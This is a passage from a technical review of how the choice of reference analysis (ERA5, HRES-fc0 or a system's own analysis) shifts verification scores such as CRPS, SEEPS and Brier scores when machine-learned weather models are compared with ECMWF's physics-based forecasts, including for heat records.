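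Choosing a different reference can also break the dependence. Hu, Dance and colleagues (2023) review methods for models with grid spacings of about one to four kilometres in *On methods for assessment of the influence and impact of observations*. They cite work by Hotta and colleagues which found that positively correlated errors lead researchers to overestimate skill. An analysis from a different forecasting system can remove the correlation, but its grid may not match and it may be less accurate. Hu and colleagues suggest using one only if its quality is similar or better. A centre can also run its own assimilation twice, independently, and use the second run as the reference. This reduces the correlation but takes more computing. It would probably not help much with the model's own biases, since both runs share them.

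### The penalty on HRES at step zero

Scoring against ERA5 favors forecasts that start from ERA5, and this is clearest at a lead time of zero. A learned forecast started from ERA5 is then identical to the reference, so its measured error is zero. HRES starts from the operational analysis, so it has a measured error at that point even if its starting state is more accurate than ERA5.

Suppose ERA5 has an error of 0.5 °C, the operational analysis has an error of 0.4 °C, and the two errors have a correlation of 0.3. Measured against ERA5, the operational analysis has an RMSE of 0.54 °C and ERA5 has an RMSE of zero. ERA5 therefore scores as the better starting state, even though the operational analysis is more accurate.

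Rasp and colleagues thought it unfair to score HRES against ERA5, so their main results score it against operational analyses. Lam and colleagues had done the same with HRES-fc0, a series of HRES starting states. When Rasp and colleagues also scored HRES against ERA5, the two sets of scores differed most at short lead times, and the difference shrank as lead time increased. For some variables, such as 2-metre temperature, a gap remained at longer lead times, which Rasp and colleagues attribute to a probable bias between the operational analysis and ERA5.

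The equation explains both results. In the first hours, the covariance is large when HRES is scored against its own analysis, so the measured error is low. The covariance with ERA5 is smaller. After several days, HRES's errors have little covariance with the chance errors of either reference, so each reference adds only its own var(r) to the measured error. If the two variances are similar, the scores agree.

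A bias, however, persists as the forecast gets longer. If ERA5 is typically warmer near the ground than the operational analysis, and HRES tends towards the operational analysis's climate, then HRES will have about the same bias relative to ERA5 on day 1 and day 10. The bias's percentage effect on the RMSE still shrinks as other errors grow. For example, a constant difference of 0.5 °C raises an RMSE of 1.0 °C by 12%, but an RMSE of 2.0 °C by only 3%. Such biases are likely in temperature near the ground, because it depends on the height of the grid cell and on how the model treats soil, snow and vegetation.

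Hills and coasts strongly affect wind near the ground, and the error of a 31-kilometre reanalysis for this wind is large compared with the differences between forecasters. This may explain why HRES's rank in the Norwegian study depended on the reference.

### The saw-tooth in learned forecasters' scores

In WeatherBench 2, the error curves of learned forecasters zigzag strongly in six-hour steps, most visibly when Rasp and colleagues plot them relative to HRES. The zigzag comes from ERA5's two assimilation windows, 21 to 09 UTC and 09 to 21 UTC, not from changes in how predictable the atmosphere is.

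A learned model's forecast from 00 UTC first has to match ERA5's state at 06 UTC. ERA5's states at these two times belong to the same assimilation window, so they lie on one trajectory of the 2016 IFS. As Rasp and colleagues explain, the learned model therefore only has to imitate that version of the IFS for six hours. If it did so perfectly, its measured error at 06 UTC would be practically zero for the variables that 4D-Var determines, but its forecast would still contain all of ERA5's error relative to the real atmosphere.

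The next target, noon, lies in the following window, where ERA5 has used new observations to correct its trajectory. The forecaster has to predict that correction as well as the weather. It can learn the part of the correction that is the same every day, such as a regular cooling where the IFS always becomes too warm, but the rest depends on observations it was not given. Its measured error therefore rises more in these six hours than in the previous six.

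The table counts how many window boundaries a forecast has crossed at each lead time.

| Lead time | Boundaries crossed from 00 UTC | Boundaries crossed from 06 UTC |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 0 | 1 |
| 12 hours | 1 | 1 |
| 18 hours | 1 | 2 |
| 24 hours | 2 | 2 |
| 30 hours | 2 | 3 |

Forecasts from 00 UTC look unusually good at 6, 18 and 30 hours because they have crossed fewer boundaries than their lead time would suggest. Forecasts from 06 UTC look unusually bad at those lead times, so their zigzag is reversed. Forecasts from 12 UTC follow the same pattern as those from 00 UTC, and forecasts from 18 UTC follow the same pattern as those from 06 UTC. At multiples of 12 hours, every forecast has crossed exactly one boundary per 12 hours, so a chart of only those lead times shows no zigzag.

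The GraphCast paper shows no zigzag because Lam and colleagues scored forecasts only every 12 hours. The simplest precaution for readers of WeatherBench 2 is to compare models at 12, 24 and 36 hours and give little weight to a large advantage at 6 hours.

### The case for ERA5 as the reference

Rasp and colleagues still consider ERA5 a good reference for most variables. It covers the whole globe every hour, while weather stations are scarce in many regions, vary in quality and may not represent the grid cell around them. Few conventional instruments measure the weather over the oceans, so a score based on them almost entirely leaves out forecasts there. ERA5 also represents pressure patterns and upper-air temperature and wind well, and these determine much of the weather several days ahead. For such variables, the forecast error soon becomes much larger than the error in ERA5, as in the example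 with a true RMSE of 3.0 °C.

Scoring on a coarser grid reduces some of the differences between references. Rasp and colleagues average all forecasts and references to a grid of 1.5 degrees, about 170 kilometres at the equator, before scoring them. This removes much of the fine detail that HRES contains and ERA5 lacks, but leaves broad biases. They find that the relative differences between models are consistent across scoring resolutions, so mismatched detail probably does not explain much of the learned forecasters' lead.

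The argument is weaker near the ground and weakest for rain. Lam and colleagues left precipitation out of their comparison with HRES because of known biases in ERA5's rainfall. Rasp and colleagues included it but call their evaluation a placeholder until they have better data. They scored every model against ERA5's rainfall, using a metric that sorts rainfall into dry, light and heavy. HRES came first, and the models with smoother forecasts did worse. The order reversed when they used RMSE with the same reference.

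## Scoring each forecaster against its own analysis

Researchers usually score learned forecasters trained on ERA5 against ERA5, and HRES against its own starting states, so that HRES isn't penalized at step zero. But the two scores then measure distances from different data sets, so the forecaster with the lower score may not be the better one.

### HRES-fc0 and the official analysis

Lam and colleagues built HRES-fc0, the reference for HRES, from ECMWF's archive of past forecasts. It consists of the step-zero fields of the runs that ECMWF starts at 00, 06, 12 and 18 UTC. They also moved these fields from HRES's 0.1-degree grid to the 0.25-degree grid of their ERA5 data. To score a 12-hour forecast started at 06 UTC, a researcher compares it with the step-zero field of the run started at 18 UTC.

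ECMWF archives an official analysis for the same hours, which differs slightly from the state HRES starts from because it includes an additional assimilation step for the surface. HRES would therefore have an error at step zero if scored against this analysis, which is why Lam and colleagues did not use it. ECMWF does use it for its internal evaluations. Rasp and colleagues expect the choice to matter mostly for surface temperature, and little after the first few time steps.

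HRES-fc0 also changes whenever ECMWF upgrades its system. ECMWF did so in June 2018, during GraphCast's main test year, so HRES-fc0 for that year comes from two model versions, while ERA5 comes from one.

A forecasting system can score considerably better when it is judged against its own analysis. *ExtremePhysBench* (2026) tests how well forecasts reproduce the physical structure of extreme weather, normally with ERA5 as the reference. It also scored NOAA's Global Forecast System (GFS) against its own step-zero analyses, which raised the GFS score by 1.39 points for precipitation, about 3 points for heat and for cold, and 8.55 points for tropical cyclones. Some of the change may come from scoring different cases, because the reference determines which cases count. The paper warns that scores based on different analyses cannot be ranked together.

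### The continuous ranked probability score

The usual error measure for ensembles is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here y is the reference value, X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast, and E is the average over such draws. The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the reference. The second term gives credit for spread, so that understating uncertainty does not improve the score. For a single forecast without spread, the CRPS is the absolute error.

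Suppose a forecast gives 12 °C and 14 °C equal chances, and the reference is 13 °C. Both values are 1 °C from the reference, so the first term is 1 °C. Two independent draws from the forecast are equal half the time and differ by 2 °C otherwise, so their mean difference is 1 °C. The second term is half of that, and subtracting it from the first gives a CRPS of 0.5 °C.

The CRPS is a proper score, so a forecaster gets the lowest expected value by issuing the true probabilities. This holds only if every forecaster is scored against the same reference. *HealDA* gives an extreme case in which both the forecast and its reference equal the climatological average. The CRPS is then zero, even though the forecast contains no information about that day's weather.

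### One forecast, two scores

In a less extreme example, a detailed reference gives temperatures of 11, 15, 12 and 14 °C at four neighbouring grid points, while a smooth one gives 13 °C at all four. The smooth forecast assigns equal chances to 12 and 14 °C at every point. The detailed forecast is centred on 11.5, 14.5, 12.5 and 13.5 °C, and at each point it assigns equal chances to the values 1 °C above and below the centre.

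| Average CRPS | Detailed reference | Smooth reference |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth forecast | 1.0 °C | 0.5 °C |
| Detailed forecast | 0.5 °C | 0.75 °C |

If each forecaster is scored against the reference that resembles it, both have a measured error of 0.5 °C. But if the detail is real, the detailed forecast's true error is half that of the smooth one. Scoring both against the smooth reference would be consistent, but it would rank the less accurate forecaster first.

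A smoother reference can also improve the score of a detailed forecast. Suppose the fine detail in the forecast and in the original reference has the same variance s², with correlation ρ between them. This detail adds 2s²(1 − ρ) to the mean square error. If smoothing removes the detail from the reference, this contribution becomes s², so the measured error falls whenever ρ is below 0.5. Forecasts lose accuracy in small features first, so ρ soon falls that low for many variables.

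### HealDA's test of unequal references

*HealDA* measures how much a smooth reference affects forecast scores. It scores three ensembles for 2022 against ERA5 and then against HealDA's analyses, which are smoother than ERA5 for most variables. The ensembles are ECMWF's own, FourCastNet 3 started from ERA5, and FourCastNet 3 started from HealDA's analyses.

For humidity at 700 hPa, about 3 kilometres up, the first two ensembles had similar scores against ERA5, and the ensemble started from HealDA trailed them by about 18 hours of lead time. Against HealDA's analyses, all three ensembles scored better, by the equivalent of 12 to 24 hours. Scoring each ensemble only against its own analysis could therefore have removed most or all of the 18-hour deficit without any change in the forecasts.

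ECMWF's ensemble showed the improvement too, so it did not depend on a forecast sharing HealDA's errors. Smoother forecasts did not explain it either, because FourCastNet 3 restored the missing fine detail as it ran. Averaged over lead times, its forecasts started from HealDA had almost as much detail as those started from ERA5.

For 500 hPa geopotential, by contrast, the scores of all three ensembles stayed the same or became very slightly worse. Large weather systems dominate this variable, so smoothing removes little from it, and HealDA's version contains some extra small-scale noise. A comparison that uses only 500 hPa geopotential could therefore miss the problem.

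The researchers also compared the two FourCastNet 3 ensembles variable by variable. Scored against ERA5, the ensemble started from HealDA had a higher (worse) CRPS for most variables and heights. When each ensemble was scored against its own analysis, the HealDA forecasts instead appeared up to about 20% better for some temperature and humidity fields in the upper troposphere and lower stratosphere.

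These shifts are large. The HealDA paper equates a 24-hour gain with about a decade of traditional model development. The World Meteorological Organization's standard practice is to score physics-based models against their own analyses, but the paper describes this as misleading for learned systems, which tend to produce blurry analyses. It recommends scoring the main results against a common reference, such as ERA5, an operational analysis or observations, and reporting own-analysis scores only as a supplement.

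Their main example of the problem is Huracan, a Microsoft system that makes both its own analyses and its own forecasts. In *Huracan*, Ni, Weyn and colleagues (2025) compared it with ECMWF's ensemble on 100 dates in 2024, scoring each against its own analysis. Huracan's CRPS was lower than ECMWF's, or within 2% of it, for 559 of 697 combinations of variable and lead time (80.2%). They used the average of 48 separate estimates as Huracan's analysis, which they describe as slightly smoother than ECMWF's.

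Huracan did best on temperature and humidity and was slightly behind on geopotential. Either a smooth reference or a real advantage on temperature and humidity would produce this pattern. Ni and colleagues reported no scores against a common reference, so the 80.2% does not show which explanation is right.

The same concern applies to ERA5 and HRES-fc0, though probably less strongly. HRES fields contain more small-scale variation than ERA5, so HRES is scored against a more detailed reference. Scoring on WeatherBench 2's 1.5-degree grid removes much of this difference. Lam and colleagues scored GraphCast and HRES at 0.25 degrees, where more of it remains. HealDA's analyses are smoother than ERA5, so its figure of 12 to 24 hours can't be used to estimate the effect in that comparison.

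Lam and colleagues tested a related objection, that GraphCast wins because its forecasts are blurred. They fitted a blurring filter to each forecaster to minimise its RMSE against its own reference. GraphCast then had the lower error in 88.0% of the 1,380 combinations, compared with 90.3% without the filters. The test blurs HRES forecasts too, but it still uses two references and so does not remove the difference between them.

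### References with different look-ahead

Two references can also draw on observations from different periods. ERA5's analysis for noon uses observations made up to nine hours later, while the usual figure for HRES-fc0 is about three hours. The additional observations make ERA5 more accurate but can also make it harder for a forecast to match, because they correct errors that the forecast still contains.

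In the earlier thermometer example, the short forecast had a true error of 1.0 °C, but its RMSE was only 0.89 °C when scored against the analysis built on it. If later observations reduce that analysis's error variance from 0.2 to 0.06, the measured RMSE rises to 0.97 °C, which is a worse score but closer to the true error.

Starting GraphCast at 06 or 18 UTC gave its initial state the same look-ahead as that of HRES, but Lam and colleagues also had to match the look-aheads of the reference analyses. A six-hour forecast from 06 UTC is valid at 12 UTC, when those look-aheads differ. They therefore scored forecasts only at 12-hour steps, so that every valid time was also 06 or 18 UTC, when both references had a look-ahead of three hours. Their main results are for 2018, before ECMWF lengthened the window for its midnight analysis.

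The times of day match only for the first 3.5 days, after which the comparison switches to HRES forecasts from 00 and 12 UTC. Lam and colleagues expected this to favour HRES slightly, so the switch is unlikely to explain GraphCast's advantage at longer lead times. The jump at 3.5 days in the curve of GraphCast's relative skill comes from this switch, not from a change in GraphCast's forecasts.

WeatherBench 2 starts forecasts at 00 and 12 UTC, so at 12-hour steps ERA5's longer look-ahead affects both the starting state and the reference. A learned forecaster benefits from the better starting state but is scored against a reference that is harder to match. The penalty from the harder reference should fade after a few days, when forecast errors have little in common with the errors of any analysis, while the benefit of the better start persists.

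Huracan's analysis uses no observations from after the analysis time, whereas ECMWF's midnight analysis uses observations up to 03 UTC. Ni and colleagues mention this as a handicap for Huracan. It does put Huracan's starting state at a disadvantage, but it may also make Huracan's own analysis easier for its short forecasts to match.

### Three choices of reference

Researchers can score each forecaster against its own analysis, score them all against ERA5, or score them all against one operational analysis. The table shows how each choice affects three kinds of forecaster, with HRES-fc0 as the operational analysis.

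| Choice | Learned, trained only on ERA5 | Learned, fine-tuned on HRES-fc0 | HRES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each on its own analysis | Helped by a smoother reference | Helped by training on its reference | No error at step zero, but a more detailed reference than ERA5 |
| All on ERA5 | Helped most | Hurt where HRES-fc0 and ERA5 differ | Hurt, mainly at short lead times |
| All on HRES-fc0 | Hurt where HRES-fc0 and ERA5 differ | Helped most | Helped, mainly at short lead times |

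Scoring each forecaster against its own analysis suits a comparison between HRES and a learned forecaster fine-tuned on HRES-fc0, because both are scored against the same reference. It works less well for comparing HRES with a forecaster trained only on ERA5, because the references differ, and a good score can mean either that the forecaster predicts the weather well or that its reference is easy to match.

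Scoring everything against ERA5 or HRES-fc0 removes that ambiguity, but the choice between the two can matter more than the differences between models. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) used both to compare four learned ensembles with ECMWF's for 2-metre temperature over land in 2022. Against ERA5, all four had a lower CRPS than ECMWF's ensemble. The table gives their results against HRES-fc0 at a lead time of two days.

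| Learned ensemble | Final training data and starting state | CRPS relative to ECMWF's ensemble, on HRES-fc0 |
|---|---|---|
| ArchesWeatherGen | ERA5 | 58% higher |
| U-Cast | ERA5 | 43% higher |
| GenCast-mini | ERA5 | 61% higher |
| WeatherNext 2 | HRES-fc0 | 31% lower |

The division between the two kinds of training is striking, but Van Velthoven and colleagues caution that their comparison does not isolate the effect of training type. Google's WeatherNext 2 also differs from the other models in design and has more recent training data.

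*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) allows a closer comparison because it evaluates two versions of one model, Google's GenCast and its operational version, WeatherGen, which Google fine-tuned on HRES-fc0. Against HRES-fc0, WeatherGen's CRPS for 2-metre temperature at three days was 17% lower than that of ECMWF's ensemble in 2022. The original GenCast, trained on and started from ERA5, did worst of all the models against HRES-fc0 in 2020, but clearly beat ECMWF's ensemble against ERA5. The test years and starting states differ, so fine-tuning may not fully explain the difference between the two versions.

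Wessel and colleagues consider HRES-fc0 the more reliable reference because it comes from a newer model on a finer grid and uses more observations. In mountains, for example, HRES-fc0 contains temperature differences that ERA5 smooths out. A model fine-tuned on HRES-fc0 reproduces these differences, which then count as errors when the model is scored against ERA5.

However, HRES-fc0 slightly favours a learned model fine-tuned on it over ECMWF's ensemble. Until 2023 the ensemble ran on a 0.2-degree grid, about twice as coarse as HRES's. Rasp and colleagues found that the ensemble's average therefore had an error in 2-metre temperature even at step zero. Fine-tuning can adapt the learned model to the local detail in HRES-fc0, while the raw ensemble has no such adjustment.

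Wessel and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction to the average and spread of ECMWF's ensemble, fitting it separately for each grid cell and lead time on forecasts from 2018 and 2019. At three days, the correction reduced the ensemble's CRPS by 14%, while WeatherNext 2's CRPS was 25% lower than the uncorrected ensemble's. A simple correction that adds no new weather information therefore achieved more than half of WeatherNext 2's improvement, although WeatherNext 2 was still clearly better than the corrected ensemble.

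Scoring two forecasters against an operational analysis can give a different result from scoring them against observations, even when both start from that analysis. *AICON* (2026) gives an example from the German weather service, DWD, which starts its learned model, AICON, and its physics-based model, ICON, from the same analysis. In May and June 2026, when DWD scored both models against that analysis, AICON's RMSE for wind, temperature and humidity above the ground was at least 20% lower than ICON's. Against weather balloons and other observations, the advantage shrank to about 10%, and AICON was worse at some heights and in some regions. Scores at the surface barely changed.

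The paper attributes the difference to vertical interpolation. AICON has only 13 levels, so estimating its values at the heights where balloons report adds more error than it does for ICON. The effect on temperature was especially strong in the upper troposphere, where AICON's levels lie furthest from the reporting heights. The paper therefore recommends scoring against the analysis when models differ in their number of levels. But a learned model can also share errors with an analysis from the system that produced its training data, which would also widen its lead in scores against that analysis. The two sets of scores do not show how much each effect contributes. *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026) takes the safer approach of reporting scores against both ECMWF's operational analysis and observations from balloons and weather stations.

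A result can still be informative if the reference is biased toward the losing forecaster. If a forecaster trained only on ERA5 beats HRES when both are scored against HRES-fc0, the choice of reference is unlikely to explain the win. For the same reason, a win for HRES when both are scored against ERA5 is strong evidence that HRES is the better forecaster.

### Rainfall has no step-zero reference

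Precipitation forecasts cannot be scored against a forecaster's own analysis. Rainfall is a total over several hours, and at step zero no time has passed for rain to accumulate, so HRES-fc0 contains no rainfall totals. Rasp and colleagues therefore scored even HRES's rainfall forecasts against ERA5.

Their three-category metric, the stable equitable error in probability space (SEEPS), counts a day as dry if less than 0.25 millimetres falls. The boundary between light and heavy rain is set for the local climate so that light rain is twice as common as heavy rain. The penalties for wrong forecasts depend on how often a place is dry. Where half of all days are dry, the penalty for forecasting a dry day is 1 if light rain falls and 4 if heavy rain falls. The penalty for forecasting light rain is 1 if the day is dry and 3 if heavy rain falls.

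At such a place, a third of days have light rain and a sixth have heavy rain. Always forecasting dry weather then gives an average penalty of 1/3 × 1 + 1/6 × 4 = 1. Always forecasting light rain also gives 1/2 × 1 + 1/6 × 3 = 1. A forecaster therefore cannot get below 1 by repeating one safe category, whereas a perfect forecast has a penalty of zero.

HRES's first place on this metric is less surprising than a win on ERA5's temperatures would be, because ERA5's rainfall is a forecast by an older version of the same model. HRES may therefore share some of the errors in ERA5's rainfall, as learned forecasters trained on that rainfall do.

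## Heat records and other extremes

The choice of reference matters most for extremes, because it also determines which extreme events a forecaster should have predicted. A constant difference of 0.5 °C between two references raises an RMSE of 1.5 °C by only about 5%, but it changes counts of hot days far more. Suppose temperatures at one place follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 °C. The warmer reference then has about 32% more days above the threshold that marks the hottest 10% of days in the cooler one, and about 73% more above the threshold that marks the hottest 0.1%.

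### Two references, two sets of records

Wessel and colleagues studied hot extremes in 2022. They compared forecasts of 2-metre temperature over land from Google's WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen (the operational version of GenCast) with those from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. All three systems start from operational analyses, so when the researchers scored the same forecasts against ERA5 instead of HRES-fc0, only the reference changed.

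A temperature counted as a record if it was higher than every ERA5 value from 1979 to 2017 for the same grid cell, month and hour of the day. These ERA5 thresholds applied to both references. In 2022, ERA5 contained 622,799 record cases, each being one grid cell at one time, and HRES-fc0 contained 795,818. Only 317,268 cases were records in both, about half of ERA5's total and 40% of HRES-fc0's. Many of the unmatched cases were close to each other in time and place. The references agreed better on milder extremes, with shares of 65% and 75% for the hottest 10% of cases.

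To score forecasts of such events, Wessel and colleagues used the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability of a record, the share of ensemble members above the threshold. The outcome o is 1 if the reference contains a record and 0 if not. A forecast probability of 0.8 gets a Brier score of 0.04 if the record occurs and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The CRPS is the Brier score integrated over all thresholds, and both are proper scores.

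The table compares the learned ensembles' Brier scores for heat records with those of ECMWF's ensemble.

| Reference | 72 hours ahead (valid at 00 UTC) | 84 hours ahead (valid at 12 UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| HRES-fc0 | WeatherNext 2 24% lower, WeatherGen 21% lower | Both lower |
| ERA5 | Both higher | Both lower |
| 5,778 weather stations | WeatherNext 2 10% lower, WeatherGen 7% lower | WeatherNext 2 19% lower, WeatherGen 16% lower |

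The learned ensembles scored better than ECMWF's ensemble at every threshold and lead time when evaluated against HRES-fc0. Depending on lead time, 39–45% of the records were warmer than every member of ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. During the July 2022 heatwave, for example, London was hotter than every ECMWF member had forecast, even 12 hours ahead.

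With ERA5 as the reference, the Brier scores for records depended on the time of day. ECMWF's ensemble scored better at 00 UTC, when it is night over most of the world's land, and the learned ensembles scored better at 12 UTC. The learned ensembles still missed fewer records.

GenCast, which was trained on ERA5, showed the reverse pattern in 2020, both for extremes and overall. It beat the physics-based ensemble when scored against ERA5 and lost to it when scored against HRES-fc0. On each reference, then, the learned model that beats the ensemble is the one whose final training used that reference.

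The statistical correction of ECMWF's ensemble also benefits from being fitted to the dataset used to score it. The version fitted to HRES-fc0 did not improve the ensemble's scores against ERA5. When Wessel and colleagues refitted the correction to ERA5, the corrected ensemble had a better CRPS against ERA5 than either operational learned model. Adapting a forecast to the reference can therefore affect its score more than the difference between forecasting systems does.

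Station readings help to choose between ERA5 and HRES-fc0 as references. Wessel and colleagues compared each forecast with the nearest station and defined records from that station's own readings since 1979, so no threshold from one data set was applied to another. Neither learned ensemble was trained directly on these readings, although both ERA5 and HRES-fc0 use them. Of the station records, 50–52% were warmer than every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62–63% for ECMWF's ensemble. The learned ensembles therefore do better against stations, as they do against HRES-fc0, but their advantage at 72 hours is less than half as large. Fine-tuning on HRES-fc0 may explain part of this difference, and the mismatch between a grid cell and a station may explain another part.

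### Hits and false alarms in the mountains

ERA5's coarser grid smooths out many valleys and ridges that HRES-fc0 represents. Suppose HRES-fc0 is usually 1.5 °C warmer than ERA5 in one valley because its terrain is lower there, and the ERA5 record is 30.0 °C. On a hot day, ERA5 reaches 29.2 °C and HRES-fc0 reaches 30.7 °C. A learned model fine-tuned on HRES-fc0 puts the probability of breaking the record at 0.8, while ECMWF's coarser ensemble puts it at 0.3.

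| Brier score for this day | HRES-fc0 (record) | ERA5 (no record) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned ensemble | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| ECMWF's ensemble | 0.49 | 0.09 |

The forecasts are the same in both columns, but the learned model's high probability counts as a hit against one reference and a false alarm against the other. Wessel and colleagues found that most of the learned ensembles' deficit against ERA5 came from records that only HRES-fc0 contains. Over mountains, the learned ensembles lost most of their advantage when ERA5 was the reference.

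The valley also shows a problem with the threshold. A temperature of 30.7 °C may be unprecedented in ERA5 but ordinary for HRES-fc0, which has no comparably long archive for calculating its own records. Van Velthoven and colleagues, who also studied 2022, describe such cases as crossings between two products. They found that HRES-fc0's highest monthly temperatures were typically about one standard deviation higher than ERA5's over tropical oceans and about one lower over tropical land. HRES-fc0 therefore exceeds ERA5's heat records almost every month over the tropical Atlantic, while the March heatwave in India and Pakistan, which is clear in ERA5, looks weak in HRES-fc0.

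Whether HRES-fc0 has more or fewer heat records than ERA5 depends on how researchers count them. It had 28% more in the study by Wessel and colleagues, but 31% fewer in the study by Van Velthoven and colleagues, which also covered only land. The second study used a much coarser 1.5-degree grid, which averages out many valleys. It also used one threshold for 00 and 12 UTC together, so a warm night rarely counted as a record.

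### Correcting scores for errors in the reference

Christopher Ferro, a co-author of the study by Wessel and colleagues, published a way to correct the Brier score for an imperfect reference in 2017. It uses two error rates. The false-record rate r₀ is the probability that the reference shows a record when none occurred, and the missed-record rate r₁ is the probability that it shows none when one did occur. The corrected scores are

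no record in the reference: p² + r₀ (2p − 1) / (1 − r₀ − r₁)

record in the reference: (1 − p)² − r₁ (2p − 1) / (1 − r₀ − r₁)

Suppose r₀ is 0.1, r₁ is 0.4 and the forecast probability is 0.8. The corrected score is then 0.76 if the reference shows no record and −0.44 if it shows one. An individual score can be negative, but the average is still correct. If a record really occurred, the reference shows it 60% of the time, so the average score is 0.6 × (−0.44) + 0.4 × 0.76 = 0.04, which is what the forecast would have scored against the truth.

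The formula assumes that the reference's errors do not depend on the forecast. That is unrealistic for temperature records, because a reference is most likely to be wrong when the temperature is close to the threshold, which is also when forecast probabilities are often intermediate. Wessel and colleagues therefore used a later version in which the error rates vary with the forecast probability, but with this change the score is no longer proper. They estimated the rates for each month by treating one of the two data sets as the truth and the other as the faulty reference, and then swapped the roles.

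ECMWF's ensemble had the advantage for extremes at 72 hours when scored against ERA5, but the learned ensembles beat it in both cases with the corrected score.

This is weaker evidence than the station results. When HRES-fc0 is the assumed truth, the correction estimates the score against HRES-fc0, a score already known to favour the learned ensembles. When ERA5 is the assumed truth, the corrected score should be close to the ordinary score against ERA5, which favoured ECMWF's ensemble at the highest thresholds. The corrected score instead favours the learned ensembles, which suggests that the estimated error rates miss something, perhaps because they are the same for mountains and plains. The method also becomes unreliable when the two error rates add up to nearly 1, as they can for the rarest events.

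### Studies with conflicting results

Earlier studies of extremes had mixed results on whether learned or physics-based models were better. In 2024, Olivetti and Messori compared HRES with Pangu-Weather and GraphCast on the most extreme 5% of heat and wind events and found the learned models marginally better. In *Validating Deep Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (2024), Pasche, Wider and colleagues examined individual events. According to a May 2026 summary by Zhang and colleagues, learned models predicted the 2021 North American winter storm well but did worse than HRES on that year's Pacific Northwest heatwave.

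Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) looked beyond single events in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and another learned model, FuXi, on all records over land in 2018 and 2020, where forecasts were available. Most of the learned models had a lower RMSE than HRES for temperature overall, but HRES had the lowest RMSE at almost all lead times in the cases that turned out to be heat, cold or wind records. The learned models also predicted too few records, and the further a temperature exceeded the old record, the more they underestimated it. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these models have a structural problem with conditions beyond their training data.

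The learned models were scored against ERA5 and HRES was scored against HRES-fc0, so the two were tested on different sets of record-breaking events. In 2020, ERA5 contained 53,345 wind records and 32,991 cold records, while HRES-fc0 contained 338,235 and 109,155.

To isolate the effect of the reference data set, Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the test for 2020 on a coarser grid. They kept the forecasts and the list of events the same and changed only the data set used to measure the error. The table gives the RMSE of two-day forecasts for the heat records in ERA5.

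| Forecaster | Error against ERA5 | Error against HRES-fc0 |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 °C | 0.87 °C |
| GraphCast | 1.42 °C | 1.40 °C |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 °C | 1.42 °C |
| FuXi | 1.42 °C | 1.49 °C |

HRES's error is 60% higher than GraphCast's when both are scored against ERA5, but 38% lower when both are scored against HRES-fc0. If each forecaster's events and errors come from its own reference, as in the study by Zhang and colleagues, HRES has an RMSE of 1.16 °C, compared with 1.42 to 1.48 °C for the learned models. The learned models have lower errors than HRES when all are scored against ERA5. Cold records showed the same reversal. For wind records, HRES had the lowest RMSE whichever reference was used, so that part of the original finding is more robust.

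To check whether HRES led on records only because the models were scored against different references, Zhang and colleagues also scored HRES and the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against HRES-fc0 alone. HRES still did best, although GraphCast's fine-tuning data included the test year, which should have helped it. The common reference probably favoured HRES somewhat, but the result shows that unequal references don't fully explain its lead.

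### A single run and a forecast of the mean

HRES is a single run that shows one way the weather could develop, whereas GraphCast, trained on squared error, predicts the average of the possible outcomes. Wessel and colleagues argue that comparing the two on extremes confuses a difference in the type of forecast with a difference in quality.

Suppose the temperature in two days could be 36, 38, 40 or 42 °C with equal probability, and the record is 41 °C. The mean forecast is 39 °C, so it never predicts a record. A single run of a perfect model gives 42 °C a quarter of the time. Over many such days, it predicts the right number of records, but three quarters of those predictions are false alarms. Counting predicted records therefore makes the mean forecast look worse, even though its RMSE is 2.2 °C, compared with 3.2 °C for the single run.

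Looking only at observed extremes also makes the mean forecast seem biased. It is 2 °C too low on average on days that reach at least 40 °C, and 3 °C too low on days that reach 42 °C. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove more generally that selecting more extreme outcomes can make even an ideal mean forecast underpredict by more. The growing errors that Zhang and colleagues found are therefore not proof that learned models cannot predict beyond their training data.

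But the difference in forecast type does not fully explain HRES's lower error on records. In the example, the single run is also 3 °C too low on average on days that reach 42 °C, and its RMSE on those days is 3.7 °C, higher than the mean forecast's 3 °C. HRES must therefore differ from a random run. Wessel and colleagues found that it was warmer than the average of ECMWF's ensemble in more than 80% of record cases, whereas a random run would be warmer in about half. The local detail that HRES shares with HRES-fc0 and a tendency to predict too many heat records may both contribute.

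Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured that tendency in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*. They scored HRES and operational versions of three learned models against the same reference, HRES-fc0, for 2022, so differences in the reference did not affect the comparison. The table combines lead times from one to ten days.

| Forecaster | Heat records missed | Predicted heat records that did not occur | Predicted records per actual record |
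|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES misses the fewest records but produces the most false alarms. When Biegert and colleagues measured squared error only on cases that became records, HRES generally did best, as it had in Zhang's earlier study. That measure ignores false alarms, so a forecaster can improve its score by predicting extremes too often, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma.

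They then used a weighted squared error that also includes false alarms, and HRES did considerably worse than all three learned models at longer lead times. False alarms made up 86% of HRES's score for heat. This measure has the opposite slant, because it counts a false alarm three times as much as a miss when the forecast and the outcome are equally far from the threshold. It also suits models trained on squared error. The better measure depends partly on whether a missed heatwave is worse for users than an unnecessary warning.

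Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid the dilemma by selecting cases in which both HRES and the operational GraphCast predicted a record. HRES again had the lower error. Van Velthoven and colleagues made a similar selection with the ERA5-trained GraphCast and found that the reference still determined which model had the lower error. In two-day forecasts of heat records, GraphCast's RMSE was 1.07 °C and HRES's was 1.31 °C against ERA5, but against HRES-fc0 they were 1.09 °C and 0.90 °C.

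### Results that held on both references

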